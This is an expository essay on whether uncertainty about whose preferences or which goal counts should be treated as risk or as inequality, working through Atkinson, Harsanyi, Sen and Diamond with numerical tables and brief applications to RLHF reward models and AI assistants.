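# Uncertainty about whose preferences or which goal counts: risk or inequality?

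## The same table of numbers read as a gamble and as a distribution

The problem of choosing without knowing whose preferences or which goal counts arises in welfare economics, moral philosophy and, more recently, the training of AI systems. A council divides a budget among residents who want different things. A travel assistant plans a trip for a client who may prefer museums or restaurants. Someone unsure which of two moral theories is right has to act before deciding between them. In each case the chooser can draw up a table with a row for every option and a column for every party, which may be a person, a possible goal or a theory. The entries, called utilities, measure how well each option serves each party.

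The theory of risk and the theory of inequality have mathematically the same rules for turning a row of such a table into a single score. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s over whether the rules also have the same justification in both theories.

### Two options

Two parties, A and B, have equal weight. A party's weight is either its share of the population or the probability that it is the one that counts. The chooser can pick Compromise, which gives each party 4.5, or One-sided, which gives A 9 and B 1.

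| Option | A | B | Average | Average of square roots | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.12 | 4.5 |
| One-sided | 9 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

One-sided has the higher plain average, 5 to 4.5. Taking square roots before averaging reverses the order, because the square root is a concave transform, which counts gains for less the higher a party already stands. A's rise from 4.5 to 9 adds 0.88 on the square-root scale, while B's fall from 4.5 to 1 subtracts 1.12, so B's loss outweighs A's larger gain.

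Both calculations are instances of one formula:

score = w₁ f(u₁) + w₂ f(u₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of A and B, w₁ and w₂ are their weights, and f is either the identity (for the plain average) or a concave transform. Economists call a rule that turns everyone's utilities into one score a welfare function. The formula can also describe one person facing two possible outcomes. Suppose someone can choose between even odds of 9 or 1 and a sure 4.5. Taking the 4.5 gives up half a point on average for safety, which shows risk aversion. If A and B are instead neighbours, a planner might pick Compromise so that B does not get 1 while A gets 9. The planner gives up the same half point out of inequality aversion, and the same f describes both choices.

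Gajdos and Weymark (2012), in *Introduction to inequality and risk*, trace the modern form of this equivalence to the September 1970 issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory*, where Anthony Atkinson compared income distributions by how unequal they are, and Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz compared random variables by how risky they are. Mathematically, their criteria are the same. Suppose A and B each have 5, and 4 points move from B to A, leaving 9 and 1. For incomes, this is a transfer that creates a gap. For a gamble, it is what Rothschild and Stiglitz called a mean-preserving spread, because the average stays at 5 while the results move apart. Any planner or gambler with a strictly concave f dislikes this change.

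Compromise against One-sided is a harder case, because the averages differ and the ranking depends on how concave f is. Atkinson measured concavity with a parameter θ, setting f(u) = u^(1−θ)/(1−θ). At θ = 0 options are ranked by their average utility, and at θ = ½ the ranking is the same as with the square root. As θ approaches 1, the ranking for equal weights approaches that given by the product of the utilities (20.25 for Compromise, 9 for One-sided). As θ grows without limit, the ranking approaches maximin, which ranks options by the utility of the worst-off party. Maximin doesn't depend on the weights, so a party with a weight of one per cent can determine the ranking. One-sided ranks higher when θ is below about 0.26, and Compromise ranks higher above that.

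Atkinson also asked what equal amount for everyone would be as good as a given unequal distribution. For One-sided under the square root, that amount is 4 each, a fifth below the actual average of 5. In the study of risk, the same 4 is called the certainty equivalent of the gamble, the sure amount worth as much as taking the chance. *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy* (Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues, 2017) points out that the function means something different in each setting. It represents either an agent's preferences over what happens in different states of the world or a planner's concern with how incomes rank across people. It is not obvious that a planner can infer from a person's taste for gambling how much one neighbour may lose for another's benefit.

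### Where the numbers come from

Much of the literature takes the entries to be von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities, which are numbers on a scale built from a party's preferences over gambles. If A's worst outcome is set at 0 and A's best at 10, Compromise gets 4.5 when A is indifferent between Compromise for sure and a gamble with a 45 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 55 per cent chance of the worst. If A's preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms, A always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

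The choice of 0 and 10 was arbitrary. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* that any utility scale U can be replaced by aU + b, where a is positive, and the expected-utility formula still holds. The zero point and the unit can be chosen freely, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The ratio of one utility difference to another does carry meaning, as Broome explains in *Lessons from economics*.

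This freedom is harmless when only one party is considered, but with two it can decide the result. Doubling B's numbers changes nothing about B's preferences, yet Compromise becomes (4.5, 9), with an average of 6.75, and One-sided becomes (9, 2), with an average of 5.5, so the plain average now favours Compromise. Adding 10 to every original entry keeps the plain average's ranking, but the average of square roots becomes 3.81 for Compromise and 3.84 for One-sided, so the concave rule now favours One-sided. A sum of utilities therefore needs a common unit for the parties. The square root also needs a meaningful zero, and maximin needs a way to compare the parties' levels. The running example assumes that A's and B's scales match in both unit and zero, which is a large assumption.

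vNM utilities already include the party's own attitude to risk. If someone prefers $100 for sure to an even chance of $0 or $200, then $100 lies more than halfway up from $0 to $200 on that person's vNM scale, so the plain average of the utilities already reflects caution about money. Applying a concave f to those utilities adds the chooser's own caution. The plain average also takes account of possible disasters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* works through Frank Jackson's case of a doctor with three drugs. One gives a partial cure, worth 90. Of the other two, one cures completely (100) and one kills (−100), and the doctor cannot tell which is which. Even without a transform, expected utility is 90 for the partial cure and 0 for either of the others.

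People still disagree about whether vNM utility also measures how well off a party is. The economist Kenneth Arrow denied in 1951 that the scale has any special ethical significance, and Broome agrees that a person's utility could be a concave function of her wellbeing, which would make risk to her wellbeing bad for her. John Harsanyi, whose theorems derive a sum of utilities from premises about risk, held that the scale measures how much things matter to a person.

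### Persons, goals and theories

In the simplest case, the columns stand for people who all exist. If the planner chooses One-sided, B actually ends up with 1, and A's 9 does not compensate B. B can complain of being made worse off so that A could gain. Broome puts this intuition in terms of fairness, which is at issue when we weigh different people's interests but not when we weigh one person's risks. He adds that the intuition settles little until someone identifies which premise of Harsanyi's argument it overturns.

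For AI systems, the persons are often annotators, who compare a system's answers so that its developer can train it. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and Liu, Shi and Sun's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) both describe the usual procedure. An annotator sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which assigns each answer a numerical score, so that preferred answers tend to score higher. Further training pushes the system towards high-scoring answers. The standard assumption is that the chance of preferring one answer to the other depends only on d, the first answer's score minus the second's, and equals 1/(1 + e^(−d)). This chance is 50 per cent when d is 0 and about 73 per cent when d is 1. Adding the same amount to every score changes none of these chances, so the zero is arbitrary,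 as in vNM utility, but the unit comes from how consistently people choose and has nothing to do with gambles.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, contrast RLHF with an election. Each annotator judges only a small part of the possible answers, and the resulting model has to score answers that no annotator saw. It must also give each answer a single score even where annotators disagree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a model fitted to the pooled choices of unrepresentative contractors combines their preferences by an implicit rule, and that the result is not the same as society's preferences.

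The columns can also stand for one user's possible goals, only one of which she actually has. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, give the example of a traveller who asks an AI assistant for an itinerary. The assistant has learned that some types of visitor to the city prefer museums and historical sites and others prefer restaurants and cafes, but it does not know which type she is. If it picks One-sided, she gets 1 if she has goal B, and nobody gets 1 if she has goal A. With goal B, she may complain that the assistant gambled with her holiday, but not that it sacrificed her to someone with goal A, because there is no such person in this conversation.

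Her case changes when many travellers ask the same question. If half of them have goal A and half have goal B, and the assistant answers everyone with One-sided, half of them receive 1. The table is the same, but the probability that one user has a given goal is now the share of users who have it, so the gamble has become a distribution. Park and colleagues use both readings. They first maximise a user's expected utility and then add a welfare function with a parameter for aversion to inequality across users. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) combine the annotator's identity and the objective behind a judgment, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, into one hidden variable with a probability distribution. They describe a penalty on spread in the resulting scores as risk aversion, though the spread may come from disagreement between people.

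Moral theories are the third kind of party. Suppose a person divides her confidence evenly between classical utilitarianism and a theory, B, that forbids killing the innocent, and she must decide whether to kill one person to save five. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, at least one of the two theories must be false. If B is false, its low number for an act represents a wrong that nobody has done. If B is true, the act is seriously wrong and the people affected by it may have a complaint, but the theory has none because it cannot be harmed. This favours the gamble reading, but some philosophers deliberately treat theories as claimants. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Cotton-Barratt and Greaves 2023) models the decision as a negotiation between parts of the agent, each committed to a different theory.

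The veil of ignorance is a well-known device for turning a distribution across persons into a gamble. Someone behind the veil chooses for a group without knowing which member she will be. If she gives herself an equal chance of being A or B, One-sided offers her 9 or 1 at even odds. *On measuring welfare 'behind a veil of ignorance'* (2012) likens the tension between average income and income inequality to that between expectation and risk in a lottery. Harsanyi thought that such a chooser would choose by the average, whereas the philosopher John Rawls, who gave the veil its name, argued for maximin. Once the veil lifts, one of the two neighbours still has 9 and the other has 1, for certain, whereas the traveller with an unknown goal has only one of the two amounts.

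### Adding chance in the world

So far the only uncertainty has been about which party counts. The results of a choice can also depend on events such as the weather or a die roll, and then each party needs a utility for each possible state of the world. A third option shows the difference between these two kinds of uncertainty. The chooser tosses a fair coin and carries out One-sided on heads, or One-sided with A and B exchanged on tails.

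| Coin toss | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 9 |

We can now average across parties or across states, and an attitude to inequality between parties need not match an attitude to risk across states. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a proposal for a robot that rewards itself for the power of the humans around it, separates attitudes to differences between humans, differences over time and differences between the ways an uncertain future may turn out. In the coin toss, each party expects 5 on average, half a point more than Compromise would give it. Yet B gets 1 on heads and A gets 1 on tails, so the result is always as unequal as under One-sided. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond challenged Harsanyi on whether such a toss is nonetheless better than favouring one party for sure.

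## Harsanyi's two arguments from risk to the sum of utilities

Diamond was replying to two arguments that Harsanyi had published in the 1950s. Both start from the theory of rational choice under risk and conclude that options should be ranked by a sum of everyone's vNM utilities. The first puts a single chooser behind a veil of ignorance. The second assumes only that the social ranking of options is consistent and respects what everyone agrees on. If A and B count equally, both arguments favour One-sided over Compromise.

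### The impartial observer

Harsanyi (1953) sketched the veil argument in two pages, without symbols, in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) illustrated the idea with a rich man who prefers capitalism because he would be a minor official under socialism. He explains that this is only a personal preference, and that the man would be making a moral judgement if he compared the two systems assuming he had an equal chance of taking anyone's place in either.

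Taking someone's place includes taking on that person's tastes. Harsanyi says that to judge whether a dormitory's menu should include a lot of fish, we have to ask whether the students like fish, not whether we do. William Vickrey had proposed a similar test for income distributions in 1945, but his observer kept her own preferences. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, points out that Vickrey's version yields a single ranking only if everyone has the same attitude to risk, and that an observer who judges other lives by her own tastes is not really impartial.

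Harsanyi's fullest version, from 1977, has three premises. First, the observer's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility and cover gambles over who she will be as well as over what will happen. Second, one option is morally better than another exactly when she would prefer it if she had an equal chance of being each person. The third, which Harsanyi called the principle of acceptance, is that if she knew she would be A, she would rank all gambles as A does, and likewise for B.

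The average follows in a few lines. Let φ(A, x) be the observer's utility for being A under option x. With an equal chance of being A or B, her expected utility is

V(x) = ½ φ(A, x) + ½ φ(B, x)

By acceptance, φ(A, x) orders gambles exactly as A's own utility u_A does. The two scales can therefore differ only in their zero and unit, so φ(A, x) = a_A u_A(x) + b_A, where a_A is positive. The same holds for B, and substituting gives

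V(x) = ½ a_A u_A(x) + ½ a_B u_B(x) + constant

The constant is the same for every option, so it drops out of any comparison. If we choose A's and B's units so that a_A and a_B both equal 1, we are left with the average of their utilities.

The numbers a_A and a_B express how the observer compares an improvement in A's life with one in B's. Harsanyi thought that facts could settle such comparisons. He argued that the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, so if I had your biology and life history, I would have your utility function. On his view, comparing two people amounts to comparing two lives that the observer might have had.

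Mongin doubts that observers who know all the facts must agree. In his adaptation of La Fontaine's fable of the banker and the shoemaker, the banker would rather be poor and lighthearted and the shoemaker would rather be rich and worried, though each fully understands what the other's life is like. To get one formula for all observers, Harsanyi needs a further premise, that they all have the same preferences about being different people in different circumstances. Without it, two observers can satisfy his original three premises and still choose differently. One may set a_A and a_B equal and choose One-sided, while the other counts each unit of B's utility double and chooses Compromise.

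Prasanta Pattanaik raised a related problem in 1968, which Hammond (2013) revisits in *Extending the Original Position*. Suppose A is cautious about money and B is not. An observer who knows which of them she will be adopts that person's attitude to risk. But she may also face an even chance of being A on $81,000 or B on $1,000. A's preferences don't cover this gamble, because they cover only gambles in which A remains A, and B's are limited in the same way, so she has to rely on her own attitude to it. Mongin and Pivato describe that attitude as purely subjective, so the resulting ranking cannot be unique. Hammond adds that the constants could be so unequal that the ranking depends almost entirely on one person's utility. His remedy is to let the observer choose between unequal chances of becoming each person. If she would accept a smaller chance of being A in return for a better life as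 B, her choice helps to fix the ratio of a_A to a_B. This works for one observer, but another might choose differently.

However, the observer cannot value a gamble less merely because the uncertainty is about who she will be. Suppose she thinks that 9 would be equally good for her whether she were A or B, and that the same is true of 1. Then an even chance of being A with 9 or B with 1 is worth exactly 5 to her. To value it at 4, she would need different attitudes to gambles over identity and gambles over events. Mongin and Pivato report that in 2010 Simon Grant and colleagues built a theory that allows this. Instead of the plain sum, they obtained f_A(u_A) + f_B(u_B), where f_A and f_B can be concave transforms.

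Harsanyi therefore gets from risk to distribution by assuming that the observer has an equal chance of being anyone, so that ranking distributions amounts to ranking gambles over who the observer will be. He arrives at the plain average rather than a more cautious rule because the observer treats these gambles like any others. Rawls, and more recently the philosopher Lara Buchak, thought that a chooser behind the veil should be more cautious.

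Harsanyi defended the equal chances by arguing that an observer who knows nothing about her position has no reason to think one place more likely than another. He also argued that morality requires giving everyone's interests the same weight. Mongin finds the first argument easy to criticise, because an ignorant observer might hold other probabilities. The second avoids that difficulty, but it does not derive the equal chances from the observer's ignorance, and it relies on an ethical assumption that Harsanyi's argument was supposed to do without.

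### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, added an argument that needs no observer. He later thought that it revealed less about the nature of morality but rested on much weaker, "almost trivial" assumptions. There are three:

1. Each person's preferences over prospects (options whose results may depend on chance) obey expected utility.
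2. The social ranking of prospects also obeys expected utility.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the social ranking treats them as equally good.

The third condition is the indifference part of ex ante Pareto. Ex ante Pareto applies before anyone knows how chance events will turn out, and it requires choosing the prospect under which every party expects to do better.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) proves the result for two people, Ann and Bob, and the same proof works for A and B. Let W(a, b) be the social utility of an outcome that gives A a utility of a and B a utility of b. Each person's scale runs from 0 to 10, and we can set W(0, 0) = 0. The proof compares two tosses of a fair coin.

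| Toss | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | A 9, B 1 | A 0, B 0 |
| Apart | A 9, B 0 | A 0, B 1 |

In both tosses, A has an even chance of 9 or 0, and B has an even chance of 1 or 0. A and B are each indifferent between Together and Apart, so the social ranking must be indifferent too. Because that ranking obeys expected utility,

½ W(9, 1) + ½ W(0, 0) = ½ W(9, 0) + ½ W(0, 1)

and therefore W(9, 1) = W(9, 0) + W(0, 1). The social utility of One-sided splits into a part that depends only on A and a part that depends only on B.

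It remains to find W(9, 0). A utility of 9 means that A is indifferent between this outcome and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of 0. Suppose B gets 0 either way. Then B is indifferent as well, so W(9, 0) = 0.9 × W(10, 0). By the same reasoning, W(0, 1) = 0.1 × W(0, 10). If we write w_A for W(10, 0)/10 and w_B for W(0, 10)/10, the social utility of One-sided is 9w_A + w_B. Nothing depends on the particular numbers 9 and 1, so in general

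W(a, b) = w_A a + w_B b

Both weights are positive if we also require that a prospect ranks higher whenever it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

The proof uses outcomes such as "A 9, B 0" that may not be available in practice. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this is harmless, since ethical theory can consider any logically possible case. The theorem also holds without such outcomes, but then the weights may not be unique.

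Trying other rules on the same gambles shows what Harsanyi's conditions exclude. Suppose each person gets 5 wherever the table has 9 or 1. Together then gives both people 5 or both 0, while Apart always gives one person 5 and the other 0. A planner who applies maximin to each outcome and averages over the coin toss values Together at 2.5 and Apart at 0. The planner prefers Together because it never leaves one person behind the other. But A and B each have an even chance of 5 or 0 under both gambles, so neither has a reason to prefer one to the other, and the planner's preference violates the Pareto condition.

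A planner who averages square roots is indifferent between Together and Apart, but the same rule causes problems in other cases. Suppose B has 0 whatever happens, and A is indifferent between a sure 5 and even odds of 10 or 0. The planner scores the sure 5 at 1.12 and the gamble at 0.79, and so rejects the gamble even though A does not mind the risk and B is unaffected.

The Pareto condition thus connects risk to distribution in the theorem. It requires the planner to follow A's own attitude to A's risks, so if the social ranking also obeys expected utility, the planner cannot add extra caution on anyone's behalf. Anyone who wants a concave rule must therefore reject either the Pareto condition or expected utility for the social ranking. Diamond rejected the independence axiom for the social ranking. Under this part of expected utility theory, mixing two options with the same third option,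 at the same odds, does not change their order. Others reject the ex ante Pareto condition, and Greaves observes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that those who think equality of wellbeing is valuable in itself have a principled reason to do so.

The Pareto condition is also harder to accept when people disagree about the facts. In the tosses above, everyone accepts that the coin is fair. But A and B might both favour a bet on a horse race only because each expects a different horse to win. Mongin and Pivato show that no social ranking can satisfy the corresponding conditions if two people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities but rank at least one pair of prospects the same way.

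Even with shared probabilities, the theorem does not determine the weights. A sum that counts A's utility ten times as heavily as B's satisfies all three conditions, and Harsanyi acknowledged in 1955 that the weights need not be equal. To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality: two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of wellbeing. It follows that we can measure everyone on the same utility scale and give everyone equal weight. The principle makes sense only if we can compare A's level of wellbeing with B's, which the theorem does not assume.

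### Unequal incomes and unequal utilities

A plain sum of utilities can count heavily against unequal incomes. Suppose that A and B each have a vNM utility equal to the square root of their income in thousands of dollars. The utilities of 9 and 1 in One-sided then correspond to incomes of $81,000 and $1,000, while Compromise gives each person $20,250.

| Incomes | Total income | Utilities | Average utility |
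|---|---|---|---|
| $81,000 and $1,000 | $82,000 | 9 and 1 | 5 |
| $41,000 each | $82,000 | 6.4 and 6.4 | 6.4 |
| $25,000 each | $50,000 | 5 and 5 | 5 |
| $20,250 each | $40,500 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 4.5 |

Dividing the $82,000 equally would raise average utility from 5 to 6.4, because an extra thousand dollars adds much more to B's utility at $1,000 than to A's at $81,000. Harsanyi's planner would even accept a loss of up to $32,000 in total income to reach equality, since $25,000 each gives the same average utility as One-sided. Harsanyi (1985) held that economic equality is valuable only instrumentally, because money has diminishing marginal utility, whereas equal consideration of everyone's interests is valuable in itself.

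The square root in this example comes from A's and B's own choices under risk. If A faced even odds of $81,000 or $1,000, A would exchange the gamble for any sure income above $25,000. The planner is therefore willing to give up exactly as much average income for equality as A or B would give up for safety. If A and B did not mind income risk, their utilities would rise in a straight line with income, and the planner would be indifferent between giving each of them $41,000 and giving one $82,000 and the other nothing.

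Once the planner has converted incomes into utilities, the planner applies no further discount for inequality. If the planner took a second square root, this time of the utilities, $16,000 each would be as good as One-sided, and the planner would give up $50,000 of the $82,000 for equality. On Harsanyi's account nothing justifies the second root, because B's utility scale already includes B's need for the first few thousand dollars, and another root would count that need twice.

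Harsanyi accepted that maximizing the sum of utilities can favor people who are already better off. He imagined two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, and the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life. Harsanyi would treat the first, because the drug would do that patient much more good, even though the cancer patient is worse off to begin with.

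### Does vNM utility measure wellbeing?

Everything so far assumes that vNM utility measures how much something matters to a person. Rawls objected that it mainly reflects a taste for gambling, which has no moral significance. Harsanyi replied with the case of someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. He said the buyer accepts these poor odds because $1,000 is unusually important to this person and losing $5 is unusually unimportant. But the buyer may also enjoy lotteries, and we cannot tell from the purchase alone which explanation is right.

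Amartya Sen raised a more general form of the worry from the 1970s onwards, and John Weymark formalised it in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). Suppose a person prefers a sure $500 to an even chance of $0 or $1,000, and has vNM utilities of 0, 6 and 10 for the three amounts. The first $500 seems to matter more than the second, since it adds 6 and the second adds 4. If we cube the utilities, they become 0, 216 and 1,000, and the second $500 adds far more than the first. If we value each gamble at the cube of its expected utility, the cubed scale still ranks all gambles correctly, so the person's preferences fit both scales. The vNM scale has a more convenient formula for gambles, but that does not make it the scale of wellbeing. If wellbeing were the cube of vNM utility, Harsanyi's sum would add up the cube roots of people's wellbeing rather than wellbeing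 itself, so it would not be utilitarian.

John Roemer gives an example in a chapter of *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, edited by Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark. Alicia's welfare from a sum of cash is the square root of the amount. Gambles excite her, and while she faces one, her welfare is the square root of the expected amount. She is indifferent between a sure $5 and even odds of $9 or $1, and her vNM utility is the amount of cash. Bogdan is just like her. An impartial observer who gives them equal weight adds up the cash, and so prefers $9 for Alicia and $1 for Bogdan to $4.50 each. But their average welfare is 2 in the first case and 2.12 in the second, so a utilitarian who cares about welfare would choose the equal division. These are the square-root averages of One-sided and Compromise. The observer can multiply Alicia's or Bogdan's vNM utility by a constant, but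 no single constant turns every amount of cash into its square root. Roemer concludes that Harsanyi's observer is not a utilitarian.

The example is persuasive partly because Alicia's excitement comes from facing a gamble. When someone hands Bogdan $1, he has no gamble to enjoy, so his liking for gambles is a poor guide to how badly off he is. A defender of Harsanyi could answer that the outcomes need a fuller description, in which $1 after an exciting gamble differs from $1 without one. But even without excitement, the objection requires only some measure of wellbeing that is independent of choices under risk and differs in shape from vNM utility.

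Greaves questions whether there was ever such a measure. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "wellbeing" and "happiness" did not pick out one precise quantity. People could say that one life was better than another, but not by exactly how much. She compares this with sorting boxes by whether they fit through a door. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger without knowing whether "twice the size" refers to side length or volume. If she is right, Harsanyi was proposing a precise meaning for a vague word, not confusing vNM utility with some other, well-understood quantity. He then showed that, with the word defined this way, utilitarianism follows from his premises.

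Gustafsson and Kowalczyk review several other ways to make it precise. We could ask how many years in one state of health are as good as a single year in another, or count the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice. Counting years works only if a life's wellbeing is the sum of its parts, and counting noticeable differences works only if each one is worth the same to everybody. Since these methods also rest on assumptions, vNM utility looks less arbitrary than Sen suggests, though this does not show that it is the right choice.

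Another reply adds the premise that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it gives that person more expected wellbeing. Broome calls this Bernoulli's hypothesis. Together with Harsanyi's conditions and impartiality, it yields utilitarianism. It also implies that playing double or quits with one's whole wellbeing is as good as keeping what one has, which Broome finds implausible at first sight. Mongin and Pivato, who are more patient with Harsanyi than most critics, write that Sen's argument shows only that vNM utility might not measure wellbeing, though some critics have treated it as proof that it does not.

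Sen and Weymark are right that the theorem alone does not establish utilitarianism. But as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk emphasise, it ties the right attitude to inequality of wellbeing to the right attitude to risks with wellbeing. Suppose the entries in the first table measure wellbeing directly, and everyone's vNM utility is the same function of wellbeing. Harsanyi's conditions then allow a planner to choose Compromise only if that function is concave enough. In that case, the planner must also hold that, with nobody else involved, A would be better off with a sure 4.5 than with even odds of 9 or 1.

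## Diamond's coin toss and the order of averaging

In 1967, Diamond published a two-page objection to the aggregation theorem. In his example, a government has one indivisible unit of a good, and two people, A and B, have equal claims to it. Whoever gets the good has a utility of 1, and the other person has 0. The government can give the good to A, or it can toss a fair coin to decide who gets it.

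| Policy | Person | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to A | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | A | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| | B | 0 | 1 | ½ |

The expected utilities add up to 1 under either policy, so Harsanyi's planner is indifferent. Diamond preferred the toss because it gives B a "fair shake". He used this example as an objection to Harsanyi's sum, but Mongin and Pivato note that Robert Strotz had presented much the same example in 1958 as a paradox about just income distribution.

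The intuition has a long history in law. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped to put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. Judge Baldwin held that those on board should have drawn lots. One of his reasons was that lots put people with equal rights on an equal footing, which is Diamond's point. He also thought lots guard against partiality. Harsanyi could accept that second reason, since a planner who adds up utilities also wants to keep biased officials from deciding who gets what. In Diamond's example nobody is biased, and the only question is whether B's chance has any value if B loses.

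### How the independence axiom forces a tie

The tie between the two policies follows from the independence axiom, even without adding up utilities. Because A and B have equal claims, giving the good to A and giving it to B are equally good. If we mix each of these, at even odds, with giving the good to A, then by independence the two mixtures are also equally good. Mixing "give it to A" with itself means that A gets the good, while mixing "give it to B" with "give it to A" is the coin toss. So the toss is exactly as good as giving the good to A outright.

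Diamond was willing to accept this reasoning for one person's choices. Someone who likes tea and coffee equally has no reason to want a coin toss between them, because she will drink only one, and missing the other doesn't make that one any worse. But when the good goes to A, B still exists, and it may matter to B whether she ever had a chance of getting it. According to Epstein and Segal, Diamond and Sen found it unacceptable that, if the social ranking satisfies independence, only final states matter, not the process of choice.

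But rejecting independence is not enough to make the toss better. Mongin and Pivato derive the same tie from a much weaker requirement called statewise dominance, under which one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. On heads, A gets the good under both policies. On tails, B gets it with the toss and A gets it without it, and these results are equally good. The two policies turn out equally well either way, so they tie. Anyone who agrees with Diamond must either give up dominance or deny that "B gets the good" and "A gets the good" fully describe what happens.

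Sen, who made the example famous, pointed out that for the toss to look fair, A's 0 and 1 must also stand for the same levels of wellbeing as B's. Diamond's criticism therefore relies on comparing levels, which Harsanyi's sum does not require.

### Averaging over events first or over people first

Diamond's government has no compromise option because it cannot split the good, but the planner in the running example can choose Compromise (4.5 each). The planner's other options are One-sided (9 for A and 1 for B) and a fair coin toss between One-sided and Reversed (1 for A and 9 for B).

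If the planner applies a concave transform such as the square root, the order of the steps matters. An ex ante rule first averages each person's utility over chance events and then applies the welfare function. Under the coin toss, A and B each expect 5, so the toss scores the square root of 5, or about 2.24. An ex post rule applies the welfare function to each final outcome and then averages over chance events. The average of the square roots of 9 and 1 is 2 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the toss scores 2.

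| Option | Plain average | Square roots, ex ante | Square roots, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 5 | 2.24 | 2 |
| Compromise | 4.5 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| One-sided | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The plain average is the same in either order, so Harsanyi never had to choose between them. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, explain that a strictly concave welfare function always gives an uncertain policy a higher score ex ante than ex post. Some other rules depend on the order only when people's ranks are uncertain. One example is a rule that weights people's utilities by rank, with more weight for whoever is worse off. If A is ahead of B in every state, the order of averaging doesn't matter under this rule. It does matter for what Adler and Sanchirico call a permuting policy, such as the coin toss, where every state has the same utility levels but assigns them to different people.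 Under maximin, the coin toss scores 5 ex ante, because the lower of the two expectations is 5, and 1 ex post, because somebody always ends up with 1.

The ex ante ranking agrees with Diamond but violates independence. One-sided and Reversed both score 2, so under independence a toss between them would also score 2, but it scores 2.24. The rule also violates dominance in a more troubling way than Diamond's own example does. The planner ranks the coin toss above Compromise, even though heads gives 9 and 1, tails gives 1 and 9, and she scores both at 2, below Compromise. She chooses the toss knowing that either result will be worse, by her own ranking, than the distribution she turned down.

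*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) gives a version with higher stakes. Suppose climate change will either help people at extreme latitudes and hurt people near the equator, or do the reverse, and that in both cases the final distribution is much worse than the present one. If everyone might be among the winners, it may be that nobody's expected utility falls. An ex ante egalitarian will then regard the change as harmless, despite knowing that its result will be a catastrophe.

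A planner who reapplies the ex ante rule at each moment also has trouble carrying out the result of the toss. Suppose the coin lands heads. Carrying out One-sided now scores 2, and another toss scores 2.24, so she tosses again. The same calculation applies after every toss, so nobody ever gets anything. If she can toss only once but can still switch to Compromise, which scores 2.12, she will switch. She then ends up with an option she ranked below the toss at the start, and A, who won the toss, loses half of the prize.

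The ex post rule avoids all of this but violates ex ante Pareto. Before the toss, A and B would both choose the coin, because each expects 5 from it and only 4.5 from Compromise, yet the planner picks Compromise. She also ranks the coin toss equal to One-sided, so Diamond's complaint applies to her as much as to Harsanyi. Adler and Sanchirico accept these drawbacks and, in a line that Mongin and Pivato quote, urge policymakers to attend to "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects".

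The choice between the rules affects how much to spend on preventing pandemics, terrorist attacks and natural disasters. Such events may expose everyone to the same small risk but severely harm only a few people. Everyone's prospects are equal before the event, so an ex ante planner finds no inequality to correct. An ex post planner gives weight to the inequality the event would cause, and typically spends more on prevention.

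### Harsanyi on exemptions and on the lottery of birth

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that welfare economists have no special exemption from Bayesian rationality, meaning the ordinary rules of rational choice under risk. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), he called those rules inescapable for policy decisions. He advised anyone who found the sum of utilities insufficiently egalitarian to give up the Pareto condition rather than those rules, though he warned that this would often put equality ahead of helping people.

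Sen answered that Harsanyi was begging the question. The two sides disagree about what rationality requires of a planner, and the coin toss is one of the cases we can use to find out. Sen is right that calling a requirement "rational" doesn't settle the dispute. But the dominance failure in the running example supports Harsanyi without relying on that label. If only the results matter, it is hard to justify choosing the toss over Compromise when every possible result of the toss is worse.

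Harsanyi also argued that the government's coin toss is superfluous because people's genes and life histories are already matters of chance. He asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Behind the veil of ignorance, giving the good to A is already a gamble, so tossing a coin adds nothing. Mongin and Pivato reply that this inference fails in the theory of Grant and colleagues, which separates gambles over identity from gambles over events.

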